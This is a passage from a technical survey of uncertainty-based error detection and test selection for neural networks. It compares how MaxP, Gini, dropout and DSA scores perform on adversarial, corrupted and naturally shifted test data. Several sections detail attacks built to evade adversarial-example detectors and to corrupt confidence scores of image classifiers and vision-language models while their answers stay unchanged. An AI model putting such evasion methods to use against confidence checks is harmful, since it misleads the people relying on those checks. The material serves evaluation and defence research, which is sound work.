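| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 0.953 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.083 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.945 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.096 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.788 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.415 | 0.059 |

With the gap as the uncertainty score, AUROC was above 0.99 for every attack on the three smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues explain this by the stopping rule. Once the true label's probability has dropped to 0.49 and another label's has reached 0.51, the attack has succeeded and stops. (The comparison contains no natural errors.)

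FGSM and BIM do not stop at the boundary in their textbook forms, but their average gaps here are below 0.1, probably because the software searched for the smallest change that would flip the label. DeepFool is designed to stop just past the boundary, but on MobileNet its average gap was 0.415, and AUROC fell to 0.79. This is possibly because DeepFool checks the label only after each step, and a step based on a linear approximation can overshoot the boundary. Overshooting could also explain the odd result in the preprint by Ma and colleagues, where MaxP seemed to rank DeepFool errors on Fashion-MNIST below natural ones.

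Zhang and colleagues also tried two testing programs, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, which alter images at random instead of following the network's gradient. A single random change can lower the true label's probability from 0.99 to 0.10, so the resulting errors don't have to be near the decision boundary. The average gaps for these errors ranged from 0.38 to 0.66.

The dropout results help explain why KL and variance did so well on adjacent CIFAR-10 images, a question the preprint left open. On the NIN network, about 5% of dropout passes disagreed with the full network's label for clean images, compared with 78% for BIM images. If the BIM images had simply been on a boundary between two classes, roughly half of the passes should have kept the wrong label. Dropout seems to have undone many of the attacks, which supports the idea that an attack fits its perturbation to the full network.

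### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Tuna, Catak and Eskil distinguish a version of BIM that stops at the decision boundary from one that always runs all its steps. They used the second, with two perturbation limits per dataset.

On MNIST, raising the limit from 0.12 to 0.30 reduced entropy's AUROC for detecting attacked images from 0.94 to 0.64. On Fashion-MNIST it hardly changed (0.74 to 0.72), and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.84 to 0.95. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* describes training a logistic regression on the scores, which can learn to treat either unusually low or unusually high entropy as a sign of an attack. The rise on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't show that high entropy became a better sign of error. If the attacked images had low entropy, a tester who treats high entropy as a sign of error would be misled,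 even if the regression detected them well.

The choice of which image to keep can matter as much as the number of steps. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) tracks an attack that pushes the average of many dropout passes towards the most likely wrong class. As in Tuna, Catak and Eskil's test on one image, uncertainty peaked near the decision boundary, then fell as the passes began to agree on the wrong label. An attacker who saves the first misclassified image therefore gets one near peak uncertainty. When Ledda and colleagues used the same attack objective but kept the image with the lowest uncertainty found so far, uncertainty fell steadily.

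### Attacks that also target the uncertainty score

Zhang and colleagues also built an adaptive attack that searches for various inputs, including misclassified images with low uncertainty scores. It starts with noisy copies of an image, combines and alters them, and keeps those closest to a chosen pattern of probability gap and dropout disagreement.

Ordinary attacks mostly produced errors with a small gap and much disagreement, while correct clean predictions had a large gap and little disagreement. The program searched for the missing patterns, starting from 200 correctly classified images per network.

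| Network | Confident errors (gap above 0.7, disagreement below 0.4) | Uncertain correct predictions (gap below 0.3, disagreement above 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 1 | 172 |
| NIN | 165 | 58 |
| ResNet-20 | 93 | 67 |
| MobileNet | 74 | 152 |

A test set of NIN's 165 confident errors and 58 uncertain correct predictions would give the gap score an AUROC of exactly 0, because every error has a larger gap than every correct prediction. The same score has an AUROC above 0.99 on the same network with ordinary attacks. Neither figure estimates its performance on natural errors. Zhang and colleagues call inputs like those in the first test set uncommon because existing tools rarely produce them, but they gathered no evidence on how often such inputs occur naturally. They also let each pixel change by up to 0.3, which is a lot if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

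They then tested seven defences, some of which detect adversarial inputs and some of which try to classify them correctly. The average success rate was 35% lower on the uncommon inputs than on ordinary ones. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since the reported drops across the four networks average about 36 points. The drop varied widely between defences. On NIN, a detector that makes small random changes to the network and checks whether the label changes fell from 97.5% to 5.5%, while defensive distillation, which retrains the network to make its gradients smaller, fell from 93% to 79%. The detector relies on a measure much like dropout disagreement, so the search had in effect selected inputs to defeat it.

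Bayesian models might seem better protected, because they are designed to represent uncertainty about their own parameters. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found that even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial inputs in many scenarios. A year later, Grosse and colleagues made uncertainty part of the attack's objective:

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta)\le\text{uncertainty}(x).$$

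The attack must alter an input so that the classifier gives it a confident wrong label and is no more uncertain than it was on the original. The attacks targeted a Gaussian process classifier on five two-class tasks, including telling a handwritten 3 from an 8. Every attack succeeded, although confidence often ended just short of the target, at about 0.948. The limit on uncertainty required only slightly larger changes to the input. For 3 against 8, the average change per feature was 0.030 with the limit and 0.029 without it.

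The inputs also transferred to Bayesian neural networks that the attacker had not used. These networks misclassified many of the inputs with high confidence and low uncertainty, and sometimes had low confidence in their correct classifications. By contrast, their errors on Carlini-Wagner images made on an ordinary network still tended to be uncertain, even when the attack was set to produce a confident label. High confidence on one model therefore doesn't guarantee low uncertainty on another. The tasks were small, with classifiers trained on only 750 examples, and the results are shown as histograms rather than ranking metrics.

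In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven papers. They considered an attacker unaware of the detector, one who knows how it works but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. The attacker with full knowledge could defeat all ten, and six were much less effective than their inventors had believed even against the unaware attacker. For example, a detector that reads a network's inner layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images on CIFAR-10. Against Carlini and Wagner's own attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

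One of the ten detectors uses dropout variance, computed almost as Ma and colleagues compute it. It had caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images on MNIST, with a false alarm rate below 1%. When Carlini and Wagner ran their attack without taking the detector into account, it still caught 75% of the images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

The detector still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to their objective, because the variance is computed from probabilities that differ by several orders of magnitude, which makes the search unstable. They changed the objective, and Ledda and colleagues report that the new attack evaded the detector 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, though it needed a notably large perturbation. A researcher who had stopped after the first attack would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

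Scores based on the density of a network's activations, such as LSA, also had problems. Carlini and Wagner tested one on CIFAR-10 and found that 80% of adversarial images lay in a denser region than the originals, even though the attack did not account for density. The score did detect the attack on MNIST. Evading it there required changing the images by an average distance of 3.81 instead of 2.05, which people could begin to notice. Partly for this reason, Carlini and Wagner caution against testing only on MNIST. A detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel worked on MNIST because attacks had altered border pixels that are nearly always black in the original digits, but this difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

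### Attacks that leave the predicted labels unchanged

An attacker can also make an uncertainty score less reliable without causing new errors. The attack in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and moves misclassified images further away from it. The attack reduces the size of any change that would alter the predicted label.

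Suppose a network makes two correct predictions with MaxP values of 0.95 and 0.80, and a wrong one with 0.55. The attack might lower the first two to 0.60 and 0.58 and raise the third to 0.90. AUROC for finding the error then falls from 1 to 0, but the predicted labels don't change, so accuracy stays at two out of three and an accuracy check would miss the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that monitors its model's accuracy and grants loans to the applicants the model is most confident will repay. An attacker could shift its loans towards people who will default, and the lender would have to measure accuracy among the approved applicants alone to detect this.

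The attack was tested on several networks with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had an accuracy of 76.01% throughout. The next table gives its AURC, which is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. The perfect, random and worst AURC values depend only on the accuracy.

| Ordering of ResNet50's predictions | AURC |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.031 |
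| MaxP, no attack | 0.070 |
| Random | 0.240 |
| MaxP, attacker without access to the network's internals | 0.457 |
| MaxP, attacker with full access | 0.555 |
| Worst possible | 0.582 |

Under either attack, a system would do better to decline inputs at random than to use MaxP to choose which to decline. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0, another ImageNet classifier, almost all of its 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The attacker without access to ResNet50's internals had an advantage, however, because the stand-in was a group of ten other ResNet50 networks. Attacking EfficientNetB0 with the same stand-ins raised its AURC from 0.069 to only 0.301.

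Very small changes to an image are enough to raise AURC. The smallest change tried without full access to the model, 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, doubled ResNet50's AURC to 0.142. Saving the image would erase this change, because it is only about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. A limit of 0.005, just over one step, raised AURC to 0.437.

These results are easier to interpret than those from mixed test sets. The attack doesn't change the share of errors, so the change in AURC must come from the ranking. But the attack doesn't help a tester who needs more errors. The attacker must also know which predictions are correct, or have a good guess, perhaps from another accurate model.

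Other scores were vulnerable too. The AURC of an ensemble of five ResNet50 networks rose from 0.064 to 0.381 when the stand-ins had the same architecture, and to 0.291 when they didn't. Before the attack, SelectiveNet, a network trained to decide which inputs to decline, made errors on 0.67% of the inputs it answered. This rose to 7.72% when the attack targeted its rejection score and to 8.29% when the attack targeted MaxP. Attacking a score directly therefore isn't always the most effective way to defeat it, as Carlini and Wagner's failed first attempt also showed.

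Ledda and colleagues also separate uncertainty from correctness, but their attacker needs no labels. An overconfidence attack lowers the uncertainty of any input, and an underconfidence attack raises it, for instance to overload a doctor who reviews uncertain diagnoses. They tested only overconfidence attacks. The most effective one pushed all dropout passes, or all ensemble members, towards the class that was already most likely, and it left accuracy on CIFAR-10 intact.

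Lower uncertainty alone does not ruin an error detector, because an attack that reduced uncertainty in the same proportion for every image would not change the images' ranking. Ledda and colleagues showed that an attack can change the ranking. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, which the network was bound to misclassify because it had never learned their classes. As the attack on the CIFAR-100 images grew stronger, the system began to reject CIFAR-10 images first.

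Ledda and colleagues call ensembles the least robust of the methods they tested, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single network, and larger ensembles more resilient still. These findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines and measures. Ledda and colleagues compared ensembles of five with dropout and looked mainly at how far variance fell, to around $10^{-6}$ for ensembles and $10^{-4}$ for dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network's MaxP and measured the ranking of errors, which is more relevant for choosing an error detector.

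*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack meant to disrupt the uncertainty measure itself. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) extends the idea to training, showing that an institution can train its own model to have low confidence on chosen inputs while keeping its accuracy high.

### Confidence scores in vision-language models

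Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, applied a similar attack to models that answer questions about images in free text. They tested four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three sets of questions. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, and the model's whole answer had to stay identical. Each test set had 1,000 items, half of them answered wrongly both before and after the attack.

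The seven confidence scores included the probability of the answer's words, probes trained to predict correctness from the model's internal values, and a measure of how stable the answer is when those values change slightly. Without an attack, the median AUROC over the seven scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the model and questions. When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the median fell to 0.09 or lower in all twelve combinations. Of the 84 individual results, 83 were below 0.5 and the other was 0.52.

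Real attackers rarely know which answers are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who assumes that confident answers are correct, lowers their confidence and raises the confidence of the rest. They could test this fairly on only two of the scores, because only those had separate calibration data. The median AUROC was between 0.29 and 0.44, so wrong answers still tended to get more confidence than correct ones. If a score detects natural errors well, this attacker can also use it to guess which answers are correct. Completely reversing a ranking with an AUROC of 0.80, for example, gives an AUROC of 0.20.

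When the answer must stay fixed, the attacker can still change the probabilities of all the words the model did not choose. To test how much the attack depends on this, the researchers also required the full probability distribution at each word to stay close to the original. About 62% of the effect remained.

A simulated system used a probe to accept or decline answers, with a threshold that let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, it accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously declined. In one combination, accuracy among the accepted answers fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. After an adjustment for how often each model is normally wrong, the system was less accurate than one that accepted every answer.

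After retraining on attacked images, the probes that resisted the attack had lost much of their ability to find errors. A separate model that checked the answers stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to it, became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed as badly as the internal scores when the attacker had its gradients. Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not attack methods that sample several answers and compare their meanings.

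## Comparisons across adversarial, corrupted and natural test data

Some attacks produce errors that an uncertainty score finds easily, and others produce errors that it almost always misses. A ranking of scores on adversarial data might therefore fail for other kinds of error. The largest comparison so far suggests that the ranking mostly holds. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, tested 15 selection metrics on 13 models and found no clear change in performance from one kind of data shift to another. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied uncertainty patterns in 2020.)

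A survey of 26 earlier papers on test selection found that 11 had tested on adversarial data, 8 on corrupted data and only 2 on naturally shifted data. Of the 26 papers, 23 used images, 2 used text and 1 used Android apps.

### The largest comparison

Zhang and colleagues used four datasets: the MNIST digits, film reviews from IMDb (positive or negative), Android apps from the AndroZoo collection (malicious or harmless), and road images from which a network predicts a steering angle. Thirteen of their 30 settings use the original test data. In the other 17, half the inputs are clean and half come from one of five shifts: corruption such as blur, adversarial attacks, apps from later years, natural shift (inputs from a different collection), or a change in how common each class is. Their adversarial digits and apps come from FGSM, BIM and PGD in equal parts, and their adversarial reviews come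 from two attacks that alter words. They count each combination of metric, setting and labelling budget as one scenario, which gives 1,640 scenarios after excluding the steering settings for five metrics that work only for classifiers.

The table gives the average number of errors found by random selection, Gini, entropy and DSA (the distance-based surprise score) across budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 labels. This average can't exceed 125, the mean budget. The three rows for each dataset come from the same network.

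| Test set | Random | Gini | Entropy | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 1 | 51 | 50 | 60 |
| Digits, half adversarial | 61 | 118 | about 117 | 125 |
| Digits, half natural shift | 10 | 69 | 69 | 120 |
| Apps, clean | 0.3 | 36 | 37 | 88 |
| Apps, half adversarial | 11 | 40 | 40 | 124 |
| Apps, half natural shift | 14 | 57 | 57 | 122 |
| Reviews, clean | 18 | 63 | 63 | 119 |
| Reviews, half adversarial | 39 | 64 | 64 | 121 |
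| Reviews, half natural shift | 21 | 64 | 64 | 82 |

Throughout, DSA finds the most errors, Gini and entropy find almost equal numbers, and random selection finds the fewest. The order is the same on corrupted data, where Gini finds 77 errors on the digits and DSA finds 115.

Not every metric is this stable. On clean digits, neuron coverage found 2 errors, about as many as random selection. On the half-adversarial digits it again found 2, while random selection found 61. On the apps, it found 3 errors on clean data and 66 on the adversarial mixture, far more than Gini. Comparing neuron coverage with Gini only on adversarial data would therefore lead to opposite conclusions on these two datasets.

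### What a half-adversarial test set does to the counts

The digit network, LeNet-5, is 98.68% accurate on clean MNIST and 50.06% accurate on the half-adversarial set. A tester who labels 200 images at random can expect to find about 3 errors in the clean set and 100 in the half-adversarial set. With 200 images chosen by a perfect uncertainty score, the tester would find all 132 errors in the clean set, 50 times as many as with random selection, but only twice as many, 200, in the half-adversarial set.

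More generally, take $N$ inputs, an error share $p$ and a budget of $b$ labels. Random selection finds $bp$ errors on average, and a perfect score finds $b$ or $Np$, whichever is smaller. The best possible gain over random selection is therefore

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{p},\ \frac{N}{b}\right).$$

On the mixed digits, $1/p$ is 2, so no method can find more than twice as many errors as chance would at any budget. Gini found about 31 times as many errors as chance would on the clean digits and 1.9 times as many on the mixed digits. It found more than twice as many errors on the mixed digits as on the clean ones, but neither this increase nor the drop in its ratio to chance shows whether it ranked the images better.

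Almost every attack on the digits must have succeeded. If the classifier is as accurate on the clean half as on the full clean test set, it misclassifies about 98.6% of the adversarial images. A detector that recognised perturbed images and picked 125 of them at random would find about 123 errors, more than Gini did.

The stated accuracies for the other two adversarial sets, 57.28% for apps and 42.89% for reviews, do not fit the results. At 57.28% accuracy, random selection should have found about 53 errors among the apps, but it found 11. The clean half of the review set should be 87.57% accurate, so the whole set should be at least about 43.8% accurate even if every attack succeeded.

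Zhang and colleagues also report the gap between accuracy on the selected inputs and accuracy on the whole test set, so the latter can be calculated. Accuracy on the apps that DSA selected was about 0.8%, which was 90.3 percentage points below accuracy on the whole set, so the whole set must have been about 91% accurate. The same calculation gives about 69% for the reviews and 50.06% for the digits, and the digits figure matches the stated value. On these estimates, attacks succeeded about 17% of the time on apps, 49% on reviews and 99% on digits, so the three adversarial test sets differ greatly in how many errors the attacks contributed.

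Odds allow a fairer comparison between test sets with different shares of errors. The formula for precision implies that the odds of an error among the selected inputs equal the odds in the whole test set multiplied by $r/f$, where $r$ is the share of errors selected and $f$ is the share of correct predictions selected. Dividing the odds among the selected inputs by the odds in the whole test set gives $r/f$, which removes the effect of the error share.

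| Test set | Error share | Errors among Gini's selection | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 1.3% | 41% | 52 |
| Digits, half adversarial | 50% | 95% | 18 |
| Digits, half natural shift | 7% | 55% | 16 |
| Apps, clean | 0.8% | 29% | 52 |
| Apps, half adversarial | about 9% | 32% | 5 |
| Apps, half natural shift | 16% | 46% | 5 |
| Reviews, clean | 12% | 50% | 7 |
| Reviews, half adversarial | about 31% | 51% | 2 |
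| Reviews, half natural shift | 21% | 51% | 4 |

Gini found more errors in each adversarial set than in the matching clean set, but its odds ratio was lower each time. The odds ratio also depends on how far down the ranking the tester goes. This should favour the adversarial sets, because the top of a ranking is usually its most reliable part, and Gini's selection covered 2% of all errors on the mixture, compared with 39% on the clean digits. BIM and PGD can push images well past the decision boundary, which may be why Gini was less selective on the adversarial sets. Natural shift lowered the odds ratio by a similar amount on the digits and apps.

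Another reason the review counts barely change is that the task has only two classes. The most uncertain predictions therefore have probabilities near 0.5, and a network whose probabilities match its accuracy gets about half of them wrong. Across all five test sets for this network, between 49% and 53% of the reviews selected by Gini were errors. A tester who saw only these counts could conclude that the shift made no difference, when the counts mainly reflect the two-class task.

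Counting errors can also overstate how much a tester learns. Zhang and colleagues grouped misclassified inputs with similar features into clusters and treated each cluster as one underlying fault. On the half-adversarial digits, every image DSA selected was misclassified, but these errors fell into 6.75 clusters on average. Random selection found half as many errors, yet they covered 11.25 clusters, and the errors Gini found covered 16.5.

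### Inputs built to mislead the scores

*Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares 11 test selection methods on inputs for which uncertainty does not reliably predict error. It uses five image datasets, with two networks per dataset. Eight of the methods are designed to find errors, and the other three, including random selection, are used to estimate accuracy.

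The researchers created inputs that a model classified correctly with high uncertainty and inputs that it misclassified with high confidence. For the ten-class datasets, an uncertain correct prediction had a top probability of at most 0.5, no more than 0.01 above the second-highest. A confident error had a top probability above 0.95. They adapted the genetic search from the 2020 study of uncertainty patterns to find these inputs. The search altered ordinary images by changing the contrast or brightness or adding blur or noise, and ran for up to 200 rounds.

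Their measure, test relative coverage (TRC), compares the number of errors found with the most that the budget allows:

$$\text{TRC}=\frac{\text{errors found}}{\min(\text{errors in the test set},\ \text{budget})}.$$

If a test set has 113 errors and the tester labels 1,000 images, finding 107 errors gives a TRC of 0.95. If the test set has 2,000 errors, finding 107 with the same 1,000 labels gives a TRC of 0.11. Hu and colleagues set the labeling budget at up to 10% of the test data and added one generated input for each label in the budget. The table gives averages over the ten networks at the 10% budget.

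| Method | Original data | With uncertain correct predictions | With confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxP | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Gini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Disagreement between dropout passes | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

MaxP drops the most, from 0.70 to 0.09 (a relative drop of 86.85%), and ends up below random selection. The drop is this large mostly because of the experiment's design. The generated inputs have very low MaxP and are numerous enough to fill the labeling budget, so nearly all the labels go to correct predictions. Like the 2020 study, the experiment does not estimate how often such inputs occur in ordinary data.

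The confident errors affect TRC differently. Adding them raised the number of errors in the test set, and therefore TRC's divisor, but MaxP and Gini found almost none of them. The next table shows what TRC would have been at a budget of 1,000 if MaxP had found the same natural errors as before and none of the new ones.

| Network | Natural errors | TRC, original data | Natural errors found | Expected TRC with confident errors | Reported TRC |
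|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 193 | 0.92 | 178 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 113 | 0.95 | 107 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-20, SVHN (house numbers) | 415 | 0.73 | 303 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 861 | 0.53 | 456 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 1,245 | 0.58 | 580 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The values match to two decimal places. On MNIST, MaxP was just as good at finding natural errors as before, even though its TRC fell from 0.95 to 0.11. On the less accurate SVHN network, errors already outnumbered the budget, so the divisor stayed at 1,000 and TRC did not change.

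DSA's results are harder to explain. Its TRC for LeNet-5 on SVHN fell from 0.47 to 0.21, although the divisor was 1,000 both times. DSA compares each test image with the training data, so adding other test images cannot change an image's score. An added error can enter the selection only by displacing another image, so the number of errors found can't fall. Hu and colleagues suggest that the confident errors changed the distances between test and training data, but those distances could not have changed for the images already there, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

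The overall drop of 39.80% that Hu and colleagues report for confident errors is also doubtful, because for two of the methods they calculated it from much higher original values than those in their main comparison.

### Corrupted images in place of adversarial ones

Weiss and Tonella repeated the DeepGini experiments with corrupted inputs instead of adversarial ones. They trained 32,200 models, with 100 repetitions for each of four datasets, and compared 39 ways of ordering test inputs. They also corrupted film reviews with typing errors, poor synonyms and wrong autocorrections. They chose the changes without using the network, so many corrupted inputs were still classified correctly. MNIST accuracy fell from 99.15% on the original data to 93.68% on the mixture of original and corrupted data, whereas it was about 50% on Zhang and colleagues' test set, half of which was adversarial.

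The next table shows their raw APFDs converted to AUROC, using the accuracies they report for the networks before retraining. The AUROC values are approximate because those accuracies were measured on half of each test set.

| Dataset | Gini, original | Gini, with corrupted | DSA, original | DSA, with corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
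| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| IMDb | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Gini did worse on every mixture, so corrupted inputs made misclassifications harder to detect with it. DSA's raw APFD on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.767 to 0.715, but the converted value stayed at 0.80, so the fall came from the larger share of errors.

Weiss and Tonella point out that Gini had an APFD above 98% with adversarial digits in the original DeepGini study and about 88% with corrupted digits in their own. Only the first figure is rescaled, but the AUROC is still substantially higher with the adversarial data, at 0.99 against 0.90. The two studies trained different networks, so the kind of input may not explain the whole gap.

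Corrupting the inputs also changed which method came first on some datasets. On the original MNIST images, Gini had a higher APFD than the dropout score, 98.2% against 97.4%. On the corrupted images, dropout led by 90.6% to 87.8%. The order also reversed on Fashion-MNIST, though by less. On the film reviews, Gini was well ahead with both original and corrupted inputs. Dropout needs 200 passes per input, so a tester deciding whether it is worth the extra computation would reach a different conclusion with the original digits than with the corrupted ones.

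### Errors, ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A later paper by the same researchers, *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022), compared 16 scores on adversarial, corrupted, invalid and ambiguous images. The adversarial images were made with FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, and the corrupted images came from the same collections as before. The invalid images were pictures of clothing given to a digit classifier and digits given to a clothing classifier. The ambiguous images were blends that could reasonably belong to two classes, such as a shape between a 0 and a 7.

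The ambiguous images had to be generated because ordinary test sets contain few. Among the 300 MNIST test images with the highest entropy, only 18 were judged potentially ambiguous. A generative network was trained to produce blends of two classes, and some of these blends were added to the classifiers' training data so that the ambiguous test images would resemble some of the training images. The classifiers' predictions matched the assigned label on about half of the ambiguous test images, as expected when each image has two plausible labels.

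The next table gives the AUROC, averaged over four network designs, for separating each kind of difficult image from ordinary ones. The autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct the training images, and poor reconstruction is used as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxP, MNIST | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
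| DSA, MNIST | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MaxP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DSA, Fashion-MNIST | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Of the three scores, MaxP is by far the best at detecting ambiguous images and the worst at detecting adversarial ones. DSA gives ambiguous clothing images lower surprise scores than ordinary ones. The autoencoder detects clothing images among digits almost perfectly but detects digits among clothing images no better than chance, probably because a network that can reconstruct clothing can also reconstruct simple digits. A tester who used adversarial data to choose among these scores would pick DSA or the autoencoder, and both would miss most ambiguous inputs.

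These AUROCs do not measure error detection, however, because Weiss and colleagues labelled each image by its kind rather than by whether the classifier classified it correctly. Comparing their two studies shows the effect.

| Task on clean and corrupted images | Gini | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, separate errors from correct predictions | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| MNIST, separate corrupted from clean images | 0.78 | 0.87 |
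| Fashion-MNIST, separate errors from correct predictions | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, separate corrupted from clean images | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On MNIST, Gini performs better than DSA at detecting misclassified inputs but worse at detecting corrupted ones. The networks and the DSA settings also differed between the studies, so the change in what is being detected may not explain the whole reversal. Still, a score that measures novelty would be expected to do better at detecting corruption. DSA's high values in the adversarial column likewise show only that the images were unfamiliar.

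### Selection for retraining

Some studies judge a selection method by how much retraining on the selected inputs improves the network, and a method can do well at this without finding many errors. *An Empirical Study on Data Distribution-Aware Test Selection for Deep Learning Enhancement* (Hu et al., 2022) examined retraining under several kinds of distribution shift. It introduced a method that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs, then selects the familiar inputs with the highest Gini scores and picks unfamiliar ones at random.

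Zhang and colleagues compared this method with others, including Gini. On the digits with natural shift, it found 10 errors on average, about as many as random selection, while Gini found 69. On clean digits it found fewer than one error on average, which is odd because it should make similar selections to Gini when no inputs are unfamiliar. Over all the classification settings, however, retraining on its selections raised accuracy by 4.01 percentage points, compared with 3.59 for Gini.

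Retraining looks far more effective on adversarial data than on ordinary inputs. With LeNet-5 and the half-adversarial digits, Zhang and colleagues gained 38.3 points by retraining on randomly selected images and 36.0 on high-entropy images. On clean digits, the gains were 1.0 and 0.4 points. Most of the improvement on the mixture came from including attacked images in retraining, and choosing high-entropy images did not help. With corrupted digits, Weiss and Tonella found a smaller benefit from retraining, but selection did help. Random images raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.5%, and selecting images with Gini added another 0.9 points.

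Retraining can also lower accuracy. This happened to 55 of 80 retrained models when Hu and colleagues added inputs that the model had classified correctly but with high uncertainty to the data available for selection. When they instead added inputs that the model had misclassified with high confidence, 70 of 80 improved, though usually by less than with the original data alone.

### Agreement on simple scores and disagreement on DSA

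On original test data, the studies agree that elaborate methods have little advantage over simple functions of the output probabilities. Hu and colleagues found that MaxP and Gini were among the top three error-finding methods on all ten networks. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between MaxP, Gini and entropy. Zhang and colleagues did not test MaxP, but in their study Gini and entropy found an average of 59.1 and 58.6 errors across all classification settings. The choice among these three scores therefore matters less than the choice of test data. Neuron coverage predicted classification errors poorly in both studies that tested it, and its results varied greatly between datasets.

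Results for DSA differ across the studies. In Zhang and colleagues, it found 105 errors on average, far more than Gini. But in Hu and colleagues, its average TRC on original data was lower than Gini's (0.61 against 0.69), and Weiss and Tonella found that it did worse than Gini on all eight of their test sets.

The results may differ partly because they cover different portions of the ranking. A budget of 200 labels covers 2% of the MNIST test images and less than 1% of the film reviews, whereas Hu and colleagues labelled up to 10% and APFD averages over the entire ranking. DSA could be excellent at the top of the ranking and mediocre further down, but when Zhang and colleagues raised the budgets for reviews to between 500 and 1,000 labels, it still found an average of 610 errors out of a possible 750, compared with 356 for Gini.

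They attribute DSA's success to its ability to detect inputs near a decision boundary. This can't explain the review results, because a network should misclassify only about half of the inputs at a two-class boundary, and more than 80% of the inputs DSA selected were misclassified. DSA must have detected something else, or the implementation must differ from those in the other studies.

*Test Selection for Deep Neural Networks Using Meta-Models with Uncertainty Metrics* (Demir, Betin Can and Surer, 2024) uses a meta-model, a second model that learns to predict the first model's errors from its uncertainty scores. According to Zhang and colleagues, Demir and colleagues evaluated error detection on original and synthetically shifted images. A meta-model could in principle learn when to rely on Gini and when on a novelty score, but it would learn this from the errors in its training data. If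 most of those errors came from one attack, it could learn to detect that attack and carry the same bias into its predictions on natural data.

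## Evaluation protocols that separate the effects

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argue that misclassification detection, OOD detection and selective classification all aim to catch a classifier's failures, and that researchers should judge all three by how well they do so. They object most to the usual test of OOD detectors, which measures whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. Suppose a classifier has learned "ape" from a few breeds, is given an image of a new breed and still predicts "ape". People can disagree about whether the image is an outlier, but the prediction is correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes the converse complaint that a model's uncertainty about which known class to choose doesn't show whether the input came from another distribution.

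Jaeger and colleagues also warn that a method can raise AUROC by making the classifier worse. Some scores require a change in training, which changes the classifier's errors. If the new errors are easy to detect, AUROC goes up even if the classifier makes more of them. Boundary-stopping attacks can inflate AUROC in much the same way.

Their remedy is AURC, which reflects the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC than dropout-averaged MaxP. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and dropout-averaged MaxP had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better).

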